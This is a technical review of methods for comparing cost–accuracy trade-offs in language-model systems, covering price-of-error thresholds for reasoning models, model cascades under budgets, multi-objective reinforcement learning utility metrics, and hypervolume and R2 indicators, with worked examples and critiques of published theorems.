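To apply the framework, Zellinger compared six models from mid-2025 on 1,500 questions with numeric answers from MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark with difficulty levels from 1 (easiest) to 5. The questions were split equally between levels 1, 3 and 5. Three of the models were reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. On the level 5 questions, their error rates were 2.8% for Qwen3, 3.8% for OpenAI's o3 and 5.8% for DeepSeek R1. The other three models had error rates of 22.0% (GPT-4.1), 24.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 30.6% (Llama 3.1 405B). The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per query and took up to ten times as long.

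The thesis gives two answers to its main question, how high the price of error must be before reasoning models are worth their cost. The threshold is $0.01 in the abstract and conclusion, but in the results, where delay costs nothing, it is $0.20 for level 3 questions and $0.14 for level 5. The $0.14 figure is consistent with the other numbers. On level 5, the reasoning models' average error rate is 21.4 points lower, which at $0.14 per error is worth 3 cents per question, a plausible gap in cost. A threshold of $0.01 would require a gap of only about 0.2 cents. That might fit Qwen3 alone, since 0.2 cents bought about 2,400 tokens of its output, but the thesis gives no calculation for the $0.01 figure.

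One problem is that these results compare the average reward of three reasoning models with the average of three others, but no buyer uses an average of three models. Under the framework, a buyer should pick the best model at a given price of error, and the best reasoning model should become worthwhile at a lower price of error than the average one.

Both thresholds are low. If a mistake means a person has to redo a five-minute task, it costs more than $0.20 if that person earns over $2.40 an hour.

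Charging for delay sharply raises the price of error above which reasoning models are the better choice. They were generally the better choice above $10 as long as a minute's wait cost no more than $5, equivalent to a wage of $300 an hour. At $10 a minute the threshold was $100, although the chapter's introduction puts it at $10. These thresholds are rough because the prices of error tested go up in factors of ten. The best choice in nearly all cases was Qwen3, o3 or Llama 3.3 70B. The experiment didn't cover uses such as web search, where a delay of a tenth of a second can drive customers away.

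Another weakness is that the questions came from the benchmark's public training set, so the models may have been trained on them. The thresholds are also out of date, even if the method is not, because newer models have long since overtaken all six.

### One large model or a cascade

The second experiment tested whether a cascade beats sending every query to the large model, again on level 5 questions. Qwen3 was the large model, and each of the three non-reasoning models served in turn as the small one. After answering, the small model judged whether its answer was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" was used as its confidence. Zellinger chose the deferral threshold on 250 questions, separately for each set of prices, and tested the cascade on the other 250.

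When delay cost nothing, Qwen3 alone generally beat the cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. Putting a price on delay favours the cascade, because its small model answers quickly. The $0.10 threshold rose to $10 when delay cost $0.50 a minute, and to $1,000 when it cost $10 a minute.

The exception was the cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B. It beat Qwen3 alone at most combinations of prices, including prices of error up to $10,000, although Llama 3.1 405B had the highest error rate of all six models. The thesis explains this with a formula for a cascade's error rate:

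e = (1 − p) × e_small + p × e_big + Cov(deferred, big model wrong) − Cov(deferred, small model wrong)

Here p is the share of queries that the small model defers, and the covariances measure how much more often deferral and an error occur together than they would by chance. If the cascade deferred at random, both would be zero and the error rate would be the average of the two models' error rates, weighted by p. Suppose the small model is wrong on 30% of queries and the large one on 3%, and the cascade defers 30% of queries. Random deferral gives an error rate of 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 21.9%. If the deferred queries instead include two thirds of the small model's mistakes, the last covariance is 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.11, and the error rate falls to 10.9%. A weaker model can therefore be a better first stage than a stronger one if it defers more of the queries it would get wrong. Of the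 three small models, Llama 3.1 405B had the highest covariance between deferral and its own errors.

That explanation is convincing, but the size of the advantage is less certain. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, which might have made its judgements of its own work look better. Zellinger expects little effect, since the model saw the correct answer only when grading. The small test set is a more serious worry, because with 250 questions, one more mistake lowers the average reward by λ_E / 250, or $40 per query when an error costs $10,000. The models cost cents per query, so at the highest error prices a single question can determine which option wins.

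### Two theorems about prices and frontiers

The thesis also contains two theorems that connect dollar prices to Pareto frontiers. The first is that the settings that are best at some positive price together make up the system's whole frontier. Its proof assumes that any setting that is cheapest within some limit on errors (and on any other priced quantity) is also best at some price.

For a frontier with dents, that assumption is false. System B's middle point, (4, 0.62), is its cheapest way to keep errors at or below 38%, but it isn't the best choice at any price on errors. The theorem excludes such unsupported points by assumption, and they are the only points that could make it fail. Zellinger acknowledges that weighted sums can miss points, but replies that a buyer with a real price doesn't need the missed points and that random mixing tends to remove dents. Both replies are sound, although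 a price alone can't single out one mix of two settings.

The dents in cascade frontiers also seem to be shallow. On each of five benchmarks, Bouchard compared the frontier of one two-model cascade with that frontier's convex hull. The largest gap was typically between 0.5 and 1.8 points of accuracy, and averaging out some of the noise reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9.

The second theorem assumes that system 1 scores at least as high as system 2 at every price. The printed conclusion is that no frontier point of system 1 dominates any frontier point of system 2. This swaps the two systems, and the 2025 paper contains the same mistake. Sun and colleagues' software-engineering tasks provide a counterexample, since GPT-5.6-sol scores higher than Claude Sonnet 5 at every price because its points dominate Sonnet's.

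The proof establishes the sensible version of the claim, that no point of system 2 dominates a point of system 1. If one did, it would score higher than system 1's point at every price, including the price at which system 1's point is its best choice, so system 2 would score higher than system 1 at that price.

This argument again needs every point to be the best choice at some price. Suppose System C has a single setting that costs 4 cents and is 63% accurate. B scores higher than C at every price, since mixing B's outer settings gives 64% for the same 4 cents, but C's point still dominates B's middle point. For any frontier, if system 1 scores at least as high as system 2 at every price, then some mix of system 1's settings equals or dominates each point of system 2, as B's mix dominates C's point here.

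### Cascades under a budget

Bouchard starts from a budget instead of a price on errors, and his results are more favourable to cascades. Using eight models and five benchmarks, he looked for the most accurate cascade at each of 500 budgets, spaced evenly from the average cost of the cheapest model to that of the most accurate one. He chose the models and thresholds on half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half, over 50 random splits.

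Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget, depending on the benchmark and the confidence score. Randomly mixing single models would also provide some of this gain. Allowing three models instead of two changed accuracy by between −2.24 and +0.43 points, and allowing four or five never added more than 0.40.

He then simulated better confidence scores. The real scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one from the same model 63% to 80% of the time. When the simulated scores ranked the right answer higher 90% of the time, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gains disappeared once the simulated scores also reflected how hard a question was for all the models. With such scores, the cascade passes on queries that the next model will also get wrong, and the first covariance in the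 cascade formula measures this effect.

The thresholds of the best cascade satisfy an equal-ratio condition. Consider the queries whose confidence is exactly at a threshold, and suppose the cascade passes them on. Then

(expected gain in accuracy) / (expected further cost) = λ at every threshold

If passing queries on at the first threshold added 10 points of accuracy for each cent spent, and at the second only 4, the operator could raise accuracy at the same cost by lowering the second threshold and raising the first. The thresholds are optimal only when no such shift would help.

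λ is the shadow price of the budget, the accuracy that one more unit of spending would buy, and 1/λ is a price of error. Suppose that for queries at the threshold, the cheap model is right 70% of the time, and the expensive model is right 90% of the time and costs 2 cents. The expensive model then adds 10 percentage points of accuracy per cent spent, so the cascade is set correctly for someone who values an error at 10 cents. A user who values an error at 50 cents should raise the threshold.

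For two models, Bouchard proved that if this ratio falls steadily as confidence rises, and the more expensive model always helps, the frontier has no dents and each budget strictly between the extremes has a matching price. The data only loosely support the premise of a steadily falling ratio. In the cascade he examined on each benchmark, the estimated ratio fell or stayed level from one confidence group to the next only 53% to 63% of the time. The condition is still a good practical guide, since a search that used it to adjust thresholds came within 0.12 points of an exhaustive search on fresh questions in all 20 comparisons.

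An earlier version of the work, which Bouchard presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, also tested a simple router that picks a model before any model has answered. The router beat the best cascade on four of the five benchmarks, probably because it doesn't pay for the cheap model on queries it sends straight to a more expensive one.

### Why a price and a budget give different advice

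The two approaches seem to conflict, because one recommends the large model once an error costs ten cents and the other finds cascades better across the budget range. Most of the disagreement comes from the error prices that the budgets imply. The table shows Bouchard's cheapest single model and his most accurate one, with the extra cost per additional right answer calculated from his figures.

| Benchmark | Cheapest model, cost per million queries | Most accurate model, cost per million queries | Cost per additional right answer |
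|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 55.4%, $12.40 | 84.3%, $79.90 | 0.02 cents |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.9%, $4.40 | 83.0%, $40.20 | 0.01 cents |
| MATH (mathematics) | 14.5%, $60.10 | 81.8%, $1,398.70 | 0.20 cents |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 4.4%, $7.00 | 38.2%, $356.40 | 0.10 cents |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.9%, $70.80 | 70.0%, $387.00 | 0.06 cents |

Moving from the cheapest model to the most accurate costs at most a fifth of a cent per additional right answer. The last few points of accuracy cost more than the average, but on MATH they would have to cost fifty times the average before a user who values an error at ten cents turned them down. Almost all the budgets in this experiment are therefore too small for such a user, who would pay for the best model. The cascades' gains matter to someone who values an error at a fraction of a cent, or who has a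 spending cap they can't change.

A budget can be too low or too high, as systems A and B show. A user with a price of error of $1 and a budget of 4 cents picks A's top setting and gives up 6 cents of value per query compared with B. A user with a price of error of 30 cents and a budget of 10 cents picks B's top setting. It costs 8 cents more than A's 2-cent setting, but the extra 18 points of accuracy are worth only 5.4 cents to them.

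Zellinger suspects that researchers favour budgets because they copied them from the IT industry, where contracts set targets for cost and response time. Zellinger argues that as AI takes on meaningful work, companies will treat it as a source of revenue, and capping its cost will make less sense. The thesis recommends that anyone automating such work should usually use the most powerful model available, because running it costs very little compared with its mistakes.

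This depends on queries costing cents, but long agentic tasks cost more. On Sun and colleagues' software-engineering tasks, running GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort for both attempts, instead of only the second, cost $2.25 more per task and solved 3.1 percentage points more of the tasks. That is about $73 per additional solved task, which is more than many software tasks are worth.

Budgets also have advantages that the thesis doesn't consider. A finance department knows its budget exactly, but the best available estimate of what a wrong diagnosis costs might be off by a factor of three. A company also has to pay for the model every month, while many of the losses from errors fall on other people or come years later, so a small company may be unable to spend as much as its price of error would justify. And if the number of queries suddenly triples, a rule based on the price of error triples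 the bill, which is a problem if a bug caused the increase, though it is correct if the new queries are worth as much as the old ones.

A buyer with a fixed budget can still work out the price per error that it implies. At 4 cents per query, spending one more cent would buy 2 points of accuracy in a mix of A's and B's top settings, so the implied price is 50 cents per error, the same price at which the two systems tie. Someone who would pay $5 to avoid an error has a good case for a bigger budget.

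## Averaging over unknown preferences in multi-objective reinforcement learning

Engineers sometimes have to build a system before anyone knows what an error will cost. Reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, has a standard way to score such systems. In the multi-objective version, the agent gets a separate reward for each objective and isn't told how to weigh them. It therefore learns a set of policies (rules for choosing actions), each with an average total reward on every objective. An operating point of a language-model system is like one of these policies, with accuracy and negative cost as the two rewards.

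Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the example of a dam whose operator has to store water for the farms downstream, though a full lake can flood the people who live around it. An engineer who combines both aims into one reward before training is guessing how much flooding the community will accept, and Hayes and colleagues think engineers shouldn't make that guess. They would have the agent learn a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have, and let the local council choose from it. In other cases the weights on the objectives are market prices, which keep changing after training.

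### Expected utility and maximal loss

Learning algorithms often find only part of a coverage set, so researchers need a way to compare incomplete ones. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms* (MORL is short for multi-objective reinforcement learning), argued that the comparison should rest on the user's utility, and proposed two measures. One is the expected utility metric:

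expected utility of S = the average over u of [the highest u(V) in S]

Here S is the set of policies, V is a policy's list of average rewards, and u is a utility function drawn from a preference distribution. Like Zellinger's average over random prices, the formula assumes that users learn their preferences before they choose.

The other is the maximal utility loss, which compares S with the full set of best policies, S*:

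maximal utility loss of S = the largest value over u of [the highest u(V) in S* − the highest u(V) in S]

This needs a range of possible preferences but no probabilities for them. S* is usually unknown, so Hayes and colleagues suggest replacing it with the pooled policies of all the algorithms in the comparison.

Operations researchers already had the first idea. *Quantitative comparison of approximate solution sets for Bi-criteria optimization problems* (2003) introduced the Integrated Preference Functional, which turns a set of solutions into one number with the help of a weight density h, a function the decision maker supplies to show how likely each weight is:

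IPF = ∫ h(α) × (best value in the set at weight α) dα

Fowler, Kim and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Solution Sets of a Posteriori Solution Techniques for Bi-Criteria Combinatorial Optimization*, showed how to calculate this exactly for weighted sums of two objectives. Their method finds the corners of the convex hull, works out the range of weights over which each corner is best, and integrates one range at a time. They used it to compare two genetic algorithms for scheduling jobs on parallel machines. It agreed with what they saw when they plotted the solutions, while some other measures could mislead. (The R2 indicator in evolutionary optimisation, which the next section covers, is the same construction.)

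### Systems A and B at an unknown price

Suppose the price of error v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 cents. System A's best setting changes at 7.1 and 33.3 cents, so its average has three pieces:

A's average = (1/50) × [∫ from 0 to 7.1 of (0.60v − 1) dv + ∫ from 7.1 to 33.3 of (0.74v − 2) dv + ∫ from 33.3 to 50 of (0.80v − 4) dv] = 16.7 cents

System B has two pieces, which meet at 21.4 cents, and averages 14.9 cents. System A must win here because it is ahead at every price below 50 cents.

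If the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 cents, A averages 36.4 cents and B 37.0. Each system is ahead over half of the range, but B gains more at high prices than it loses at low ones. B has the higher average only when the upper limit is above about 89 cents. An evaluator might pick 50 or 100 just because it is a round number, but A ranks first with a limit of 50 and B with a limit of 100.

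The maximal utility loss also depends on the price range. With the two systems pooled as S*, B's largest loss is 4.1 cents, at a price of 21.4 cents. A has no loss at prices up to 50 cents, but its loss then grows by 0.12 cents for each additional cent of price, reaching 6 cents at a price of 100 cents. So A has the smaller maximal loss on the first range and B on the second. If the price has no upper limit, A's loss is unbounded.

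### How the cost scale sets the prices

An evaluator with no information about preferences might just treat them all as equally likely. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011), which applies the Integrated Preference Functional to automated planning, allows a uniform density in that case. The trouble is that preferences which are uniform in one quantity aren't uniform in another. Most evaluators in this field spread the weights evenly, and not the prices. Applied to accuracy and cost, the recipe draws a weight w uniformly between 0 and 1 and divides the cost by some scale s to make the two objectives comparable:

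score = w × accuracy − (1 − w) × cost / s

This is a weighted sum with price v = s × w / (1 − w), which rearranges to w = v / (s + v). Substituting that into the score gives

score = (v × accuracy − cost) / (s + v)

Two things now determine how much each price counts. Drawing w uniformly gives the price v a density of s / (s + v)², which is the derivative of w with respect to v. The score also divides the utility in cents by s + v, so high prices count for less again. Together they weight each price in proportion to s / (s + v)³. Scaling this so that the total weight is one gives

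weight on price v = 2s² / (s + v)³

The average score is the average best utility in cents under these weights, divided by 2s. The average price under these weights is s, and half of the weight falls on prices below about 0.41s. The scale s, which was meant to make the objectives comparable, is therefore an assumption about how much users care about errors.

For A and B, an obvious scale s is 10 cents, the cost of the most expensive setting. At that scale A wins, 0.298 to 0.267. If the evaluator records costs in dollars without rescaling them, s is 100 cents and B wins, 0.418 to 0.383. The two tie at a scale of about 28 cents.

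| Assumed preferences | Weight on prices above 50 cents | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price uniform from 0 to 50 cents | none | 16.7 cents | 14.9 cents |
| Price uniform from 0 to 100 cents | 50% | 36.4 cents | 37.0 cents |
| Weights uniform, s = 10 cents | 3% | 0.298 | 0.267 |
| Weights uniform, s = 100 cents | 44% | 0.383 | 0.418 |

The division by s + v also matters when the average runs over different people. With prices, a cent gained by one user counts the same as a cent gained by another. With weights, if s is 10, a cent gained by a user whose price is 90 cents counts a fifth as much as a cent gained by a user whose price is 10 cents. An evaluator might have a reason to discount users with expensive errors, but it would be odd to do so unintentionally.

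MORL-Baselines' *Performance indicators*, the documentation of a multi-objective reinforcement learning library, describes a function for maximal utility loss. Its default utility multiplies the rewards by the weights in whatever units they have, which leaves the choice of units to whoever designed the rewards.

Drawing weights uniformly can also be a poor way to search for policies. Hayes and colleagues simulated a dam and trained 30 policies, each on a weight drawn uniformly. Most landed close to one point, with a score of about −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for unmet demand. Das and Dennis described this problem, in which evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced points. In the dam simulation, an algorithm that directly rewards variety produced a much wider spread from a single training run.

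### Utility of the average, or average of the utility

The expected utility metric applies the user's utility function to average rewards. The other possibility is to apply it to the outcome of each run and average afterwards. With R for the rewards of one run and E for the average over runs, the two criteria are

utility of average returns = u(E[R])

average utility of returns = E[u(R)]

The literature distinguishes scalarised expected returns (SER), the utility of the average return, from expected scalarised returns (ESR), the average utility of individual returns. The two are equal for a linear utility, because E[w·R + b] = w·E[R] + b. A user with a constant price of error therefore needs only average cost and accuracy.

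They differ when the user is averse to risk. Suppose a small firm has one large job, and System B's costs for that job are in thousands of dollars. Success is worth 50 to the firm, and a cost of c thousand dollars counts as a loss of c²/5, because large bills hurt it disproportionately. The firm can use B's middle setting, which costs $4,000 and succeeds 62% of the time. Or it can choose at random, using the $10,000 setting with probability 1/3 and the cheapest setting otherwise. The random choice also costs $4,000 on average, and it succeeds 64% of the time.

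| | Middle setting | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of average returns | 0.62 × 50 − 4²/5 = 27.8 | 0.64 × 50 − 4²/5 = 28.8 |
| Average utility of returns | 27.8 | 0.64 × 50 − 34/5 = 25.2 |

The average of the squared cost is (2 × 1 + 100) / 3 = 34, far above the square of the average cost. So the random draw is better on the first criterion but worse on the second, which is the right one for a single job. The same issue arises in a cascade, where costs vary even without a random draw because a query costs much more when the cheap model passes it on.

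Which criterion applies depends on whether the average outcome or each single outcome matters to the user. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose employer doesn't mind an occasional late arrival. Early days make up for late ones, so the average journey time matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters separately. For a patient who chooses a treatment once, *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) warns that optimising the utility of the average could produce a different policy, possibly with catastrophic results. A company with a million queries a month is much closer to the first commuter, because its monthly bill stays close to the expected one.

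A published frontier that reports only average cost and accuracy is enough for the first criterion, but the second also requires the distribution of costs. A non-linear utility also makes training harder. Standard reinforcement learning values an action by adding its immediate reward to the best expected reward afterwards. When the utility is non-linear, the value of later rewards depends on how much the agent has already collected, so adding the two no longer gives the right value. *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function* (2025) reports that single-objective methods are often biased on such problems.

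### Preferences without a utility function or a best policy

Averaging over utility functions also assumes that users' preferences can take that form, and that some policy is best for each function. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, studies when these assumptions hold. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions.)

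When utility is applied to average returns, a best policy exists for any given starting state if the utility function is continuous. This is because the average returns an agent can reach by randomly mixing policies form a closed, bounded region, and a continuous function always has a maximum on such a region.

An optimal policy may not exist even if the utility function increases with every objective. In Rodriguez-Soto's example, one action earns (1, 0), another earns (0, 1), and the utility is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its utility is 2 − p/2 for any positive p but only 1 when p is zero. Lowering a positive p always raises the utility, and there is no smallest positive p, so no policy is optimal. A manager who insists that people review some of the answers, but wants as few reviews as possible, has a preference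 like this.

Finding a policy that is best from every state is harder still. Suppose total rewards (x, y) have utility x² + y², the first stage earns (1, 0), and the second stage offers a choice between (0, 6) and (4, 4). Counting from the start, the totals are (1, 6) and (5, 4), with utilities of 37 and 41, so the agent should plan to take (4, 4). Counting from the second stage, the utilities are 36 and 32, so (0, 6) looks better. Rodriguez-Soto uses the term "contradictory policy" for a plan that looks best at the start but wrong halfway through.

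This never happens with weighted sums, because earlier rewards add the same amount to every option. The money an agent has already spent on a task doesn't affect whether it should continue for a user with a constant price of error, but it does for the small firm with the c²/5 loss, because each further thousand dollars adds more to the loss than the one before.

The guarantees are weaker for the average utility of returns. Linear utilities, with or without an added constant, still always have a best policy. For other continuous functions, the proof relies on the unproved assumption that policies which look only at the current state can produce any total that some policy can.

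Some preferences have no utility function. The standard example is a lexicographic order, in which the user compares accuracy first and looks at cost only to break ties, and so would accept any extra cost for any gain in accuracy. Mixing can make the gain arbitrarily small while the extra cost stays large, so no finite price of error is high enough. An infinite price would ignore cost even in a tie. Rodriguez-Soto cites proofs that non-linear functions also fail.

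Rodriguez-Soto's main theorem on preferences gives a utility function that has the same best policies as the preference but may rank the others differently. It requires that the user can compare any two options, that the comparisons are consistent, and that each state has a best policy. The proof assigns positive numbers to the best outcomes and zero to everything else. This is of little use for the expected utility metric, which depends on how much worse the second-best policy is.

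The theorem also covers the average utility of returns, but it is too strong in that case. Suppose a doctor with one dose and two equally sick patients would rather toss a coin than pick either patient, and ranks the other lotteries by how close they are to a fair toss. This preference meets all three conditions. But the average utility of the toss is halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both, and no utility function makes the toss the only best choice. The mistake in the proof is that it sets the average utility of each lottery separately, when the utilities of the outcomes already determine it.

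### What an average can hide

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, September 2026) examines relabelling, a training shortcut that can leave an agent serving only some preferences. Bonin, Strickland and Durand trained single policies that take the user's weights as an input and are supposed to behave accordingly. After each attempt, if the agent was asked for one trade-off and achieved another, relabelling changes the training record to show the achieved trade-off as the request.

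They tested four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, giving 36 combinations. Even after they corrected a flaw in how the standard shortcut handles costs, the shortcut worsened results in 19 combinations and improved them in only one. On a one-legged hopping robot with two objectives, it reduced expected utility from 178.3 to 81.7. The agent falls over early in training, achieves some narrow trade-off as it falls, and then learns as if every user had wanted that trade-off.

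Bonin and colleagues calculated the abandoned preference mass, the share of possible weights at which the policy gives less than 90% of the utility that ordinary training gives. It averaged 69% in the 19 harmed combinations. Blending three parts requested trade-off with one part achieved reduced it to 6%. The number of distinct trade-offs a policy offers was a much poorer guide to these losses, because on the hopping robot one policy kept its variety while losing value at every weight.

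The one combination that improved is the best example of what an average leaves out. Expected utility on a four-legged robot task rose from 108 to 124, yet 10% of the weights counted as abandoned. Bonin and colleagues call this benign specialisation, and it may be benign for a designer who cares about the total, but a user whose weights are in that 10% would disagree.

They treated hypervolume as a secondary measure because the dominated area depends on the chosen reference point. Their rule was to report a hypervolume result only if its direction was the same for two reference points and two ways of normalising the objectives, and the paper gives no hypervolume figures. Hayes and colleagues do compare the two measures on their dam problem. At the seventh round of training, expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by 30%, which they take as a sign that hypervolume doesn't reflect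 what the user gains. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because adding a constant to a utility function changes the percentages without changing any choices, and moving the reference point has a similar effect on hypervolume.

Percentages cause the same difficulty for abandoned preferences, as A and B show. With prices uniform from 0 to 100 cents, replacing A with B raises average utility by 0.6 cents, but the abandoned share is 32%, because every user with a price below 32 cents keeps less than 90% of their previous utility. Replacing B with A lowers the average and abandons nobody, since even at a price of 100 cents utility falls only 7%, from 82 to 76 cents. But that 6-cent loss is larger than the loss to any user when B replaces A. If the evaluator instead counts what users pay plus what they lose from errors, the totals at 100 cents are 24 for A and 18 for B, so A looks a third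 worse, although the loss is still 6 cents.

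## Hypervolume and R2 in evolutionary optimisation

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, vary them at random and discard the worse ones. On a problem with several objectives they produce a set of trade-offs, so researchers comparing two such algorithms have the same difficulty as a buyer comparing A and B. They mostly use hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of points dominates, which is an area when the only objectives are cost and accuracy. A setting dominates everything that costs more and is less accurate, however high the cost, so researchers bound the region with a reference point, the worst cost and accuracy that still count.

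### Computing the area

Put the reference point at an accuracy of 0 and a cost of r cents. At every budget up to r, the region is as tall as the best accuracy available at that budget, so its area is the area under the budget staircase:

hypervolume = sum over the settings of accuracy × (cost of the next setting − own cost)

For the most expensive setting, r takes the place of the next cost. At r = 20 cents:

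- System A: 0.60 × 1 + 0.74 × 2 + 0.80 × 16 = 14.88
- System B: 0.50 × 3 + 0.62 × 6 + 0.92 × 10 = 14.42

A has the larger hypervolume when r is 20 cents, but B has the larger one at 25 cents, by 19.02 to 18.88. Raising r by one cent adds a strip one cent wide and as tall as the system's best accuracy, which is 0.80 for A and 0.92 for B. B therefore gains 0.12 on A with each extra cent and draws level at 23.8 cents. Whenever two systems differ in best accuracy, the one with the higher best accuracy has the larger hypervolume if r is large enough, whatever its most accurate setting costs.

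Unlike with equal weights, the unit of cost doesn't affect which frontier has the larger hypervolume, provided the evaluator also converts the reference point r. Switching from cents to dollars, for example, divides both areas by 100.

### What the area means to a user

Dividing the area by r gives the average height of the staircase. This is the average best accuracy for a user whose budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to r, counting budgets too small for any setting as an accuracy of 0. At r = 20, the average is 0.744 for A and 0.721 for B. The user in this reading never has more than r to spend and puts no value on money left over. (An area metric for routers, which a later section covers, rests on a similar average.)

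The same number is also a probability. Suppose the user draws a budget at random between 0 and 20 cents and a required accuracy at random between 0 and 1. The chance that a system meets the requirement at a given budget is its best accuracy at that budget. Over all budgets, A meets the user's goal 74.4% of the time and B 72.1%. *Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume* (Auger, Bader and colleagues, 2009) uses this reading to estimate hypervolume by drawing random goals and counting the share that a set meets. The estimate isn't needed for two objectives, but the work needed to calculate hypervolume exactly grows very quickly with the number of objectives, and the paper's tests went up to 25.

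Slicing the area horizontally gives a third reading, in money. For a required accuracy up to 0.60, A's cheapest adequate setting costs 1 cent and saves 19 cents against the reference cost. The next 14 points of accuracy save 18 cents, and the next 6 save 16:

0.60 × 19 + 0.14 × 18 + 0.06 × 16 = 14.88

If the requirement is above 0.80, the user saves nothing, as if they had paid the full 20 cents. The reference cost is therefore a penalty for a requirement that the system can't meet. Including penalties, the user's average cost is 20 − 14.88 = 5.12 cents with A and 5.58 cents with B. Anyone choosing r can set it to what an unmet requirement would cost them, and B is the better system if that is more than 23.8 cents.

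All three readings apply the limit to single queries. If the limit applies to average spending instead, the user can mix settings, and the relevant area is that under the convex hull. At r = 20, A's area then rises only to 15.01 but B's rises to 15.59, so B ranks higher, and the tie point moves down to 15.2 cents.

### Pareto compliance

Hypervolume's main attraction for researchers is that it respects dominance between sets. Tu and colleagues define the property in two strengths:

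- An indicator is weakly Pareto compliant if a set never scores lower than one it dominates.
- It is strictly Pareto compliant if a set always scores higher than one it dominates.

Hypervolume is strictly compliant because a dominating set covers all the area the other set covers, plus some more. The proof requires every point to be better than the reference point on both objectives. With a reference cost of 8 cents, B scores the same with or without its 10-cent setting. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the evaluator places the reference point just behind the best frontier found, so only the best algorithm scores above zero.

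An average over weighted sums, which the expected utility metric often uses, is only weakly Pareto compliant. Removing B's middle setting, which is not the best choice at any price of error, leaves the average unchanged but lowers B's hypervolume by 0.12 × 6 = 0.72 at any reference cost of 10 cents or more. The right indicator depends on whether the user has a price of error or a budget.

Some popular indicators lack even the weak property. The inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance from points spread along the best possible frontier to the nearest point in the set. Tanabe and Li (2023), in *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*, used it to score ten artificial sets. IGD ranked one set third and another sixth, although the set ranked sixth dominated every point of the set ranked third. The dominated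 set scored better because it was more spread out and so closer to more of the frontier. Hypervolume ordered the two correctly, with the dominating set fifth and the dominated set sixth.

Pareto compliance does not determine how to rank frontiers that cross, so two strictly compliant indicators can disagree about them. Zitzler and colleagues, in describing the limits of scoring one set at a time, pointed out that a higher hypervolume shows only that the other set does not dominate. Even so, hypervolume has become the default. In *Large Language Model-Based Benchmarking Experiment Settings for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, Pang and Ishibuchi (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 ten times each to recommend a single indicator. Both models recommended hypervolume every time, and neither gave Pareto compliance as the reason.

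### R2, the average best scalarised value

Hansen and Jaszkiewicz introduced the R2 indicator in 1998. Like the expected utility metric of reinforcement learning, it lets each of many imagined users pick their favourite point and averages the results. Tu and colleagues call any such average of best scalarised values an R2 utility. What researchers usually mean by R2 is the version with Chebyshev scores, the worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point, and weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. Tu and colleagues remark that the even spread was mostly a matter of convenience. If the ideal is a free system that is always right, then

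R2 = ∫ from 0 to 1 of [the lowest value, over the settings, of max(w × cost / s, (1 − w) × (1 − accuracy))] dw

where s converts cost into the same scale as accuracy. Lower is better, because the formula averages shortfalls.

With s = 10 cents, A scores 0.132 and B scores 0.163, so A is better, since lower scores are preferred. With s = 100 cents, A scores 0.101 and B scores 0.058, so B is better. The two tie at a scale of about 25 cents, close to the reference cost at which their hypervolumes tie.

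Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024), in *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration*, argue that an ideal point is often easier to specify than a worst acceptable one. This is true of accuracy and cost, where the ideal is an accuracy of 1 and a cost of 0. But the evaluator still has to choose s, and that choice decides whether A or B wins.

They also calculated reference values to help interpret scores. When both objectives run from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst), a single point at the ideal scores 0 and one at the worst corner scores 0.75. A full straight-line frontier scores 1/6. Frontiers that bulge towards the ideal score lower, and those that bend away from it score higher.

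### Why a finite list of weights misses improvements

Software usually replaces the integral with an average over a list of weights, which is simple but not strictly compliant. With weights 0, 0.5 and 1 and s = 10 cents, A's best shortfalls are 0.20, 0.13 and 0.10, which average 0.143. Suppose A gains a fourth setting at 3 cents and 78% accuracy. No existing setting dominates it, so the enlarged set dominates the old one. But the new setting's shortfalls at the three weights are 0.22, 0.15 and 0.30, all worse than A's existing best, so the average stays at 0.143.

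Adding the new setting does lower the integral. At a weight of 0.42, between two of the weights on the list, the setting cuts the best shortfall from 0.150 to 0.127. Schäpermeier and Kerschke show that a new frontier point always lowers the integral, because each frontier point is the only best choice over some band of weights. These bands also make it possible to calculate the integral exactly. For A, the middle setting is best for weights from 0.39 to 0.67. Its shortfall comes from errors below 0.57 and from cost above 0.57, and each piece is easy to integrate. With two objectives, the calculation requires only sorting the points by cost and going through them once.

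The exact version matters less as the list of weights gets longer. When Schäpermeier and Kerschke compared the two versions on the best of 100,000 random solutions to a test problem, about 1,000 weights came close enough to the exact value. The lost strictness therefore matters mostly when an evaluator uses few weights or looks for small improvements in sets that are already good. The journal version, *R2 v2* (2025), adds a way to update the score when a point enters or leaves the set, without recomputing it from scratch. *Computing the Integral R2 Indicator by Perspective Mapping and Box Decomposition* (Emmerich, 2026) gives another way to compute the same integral.

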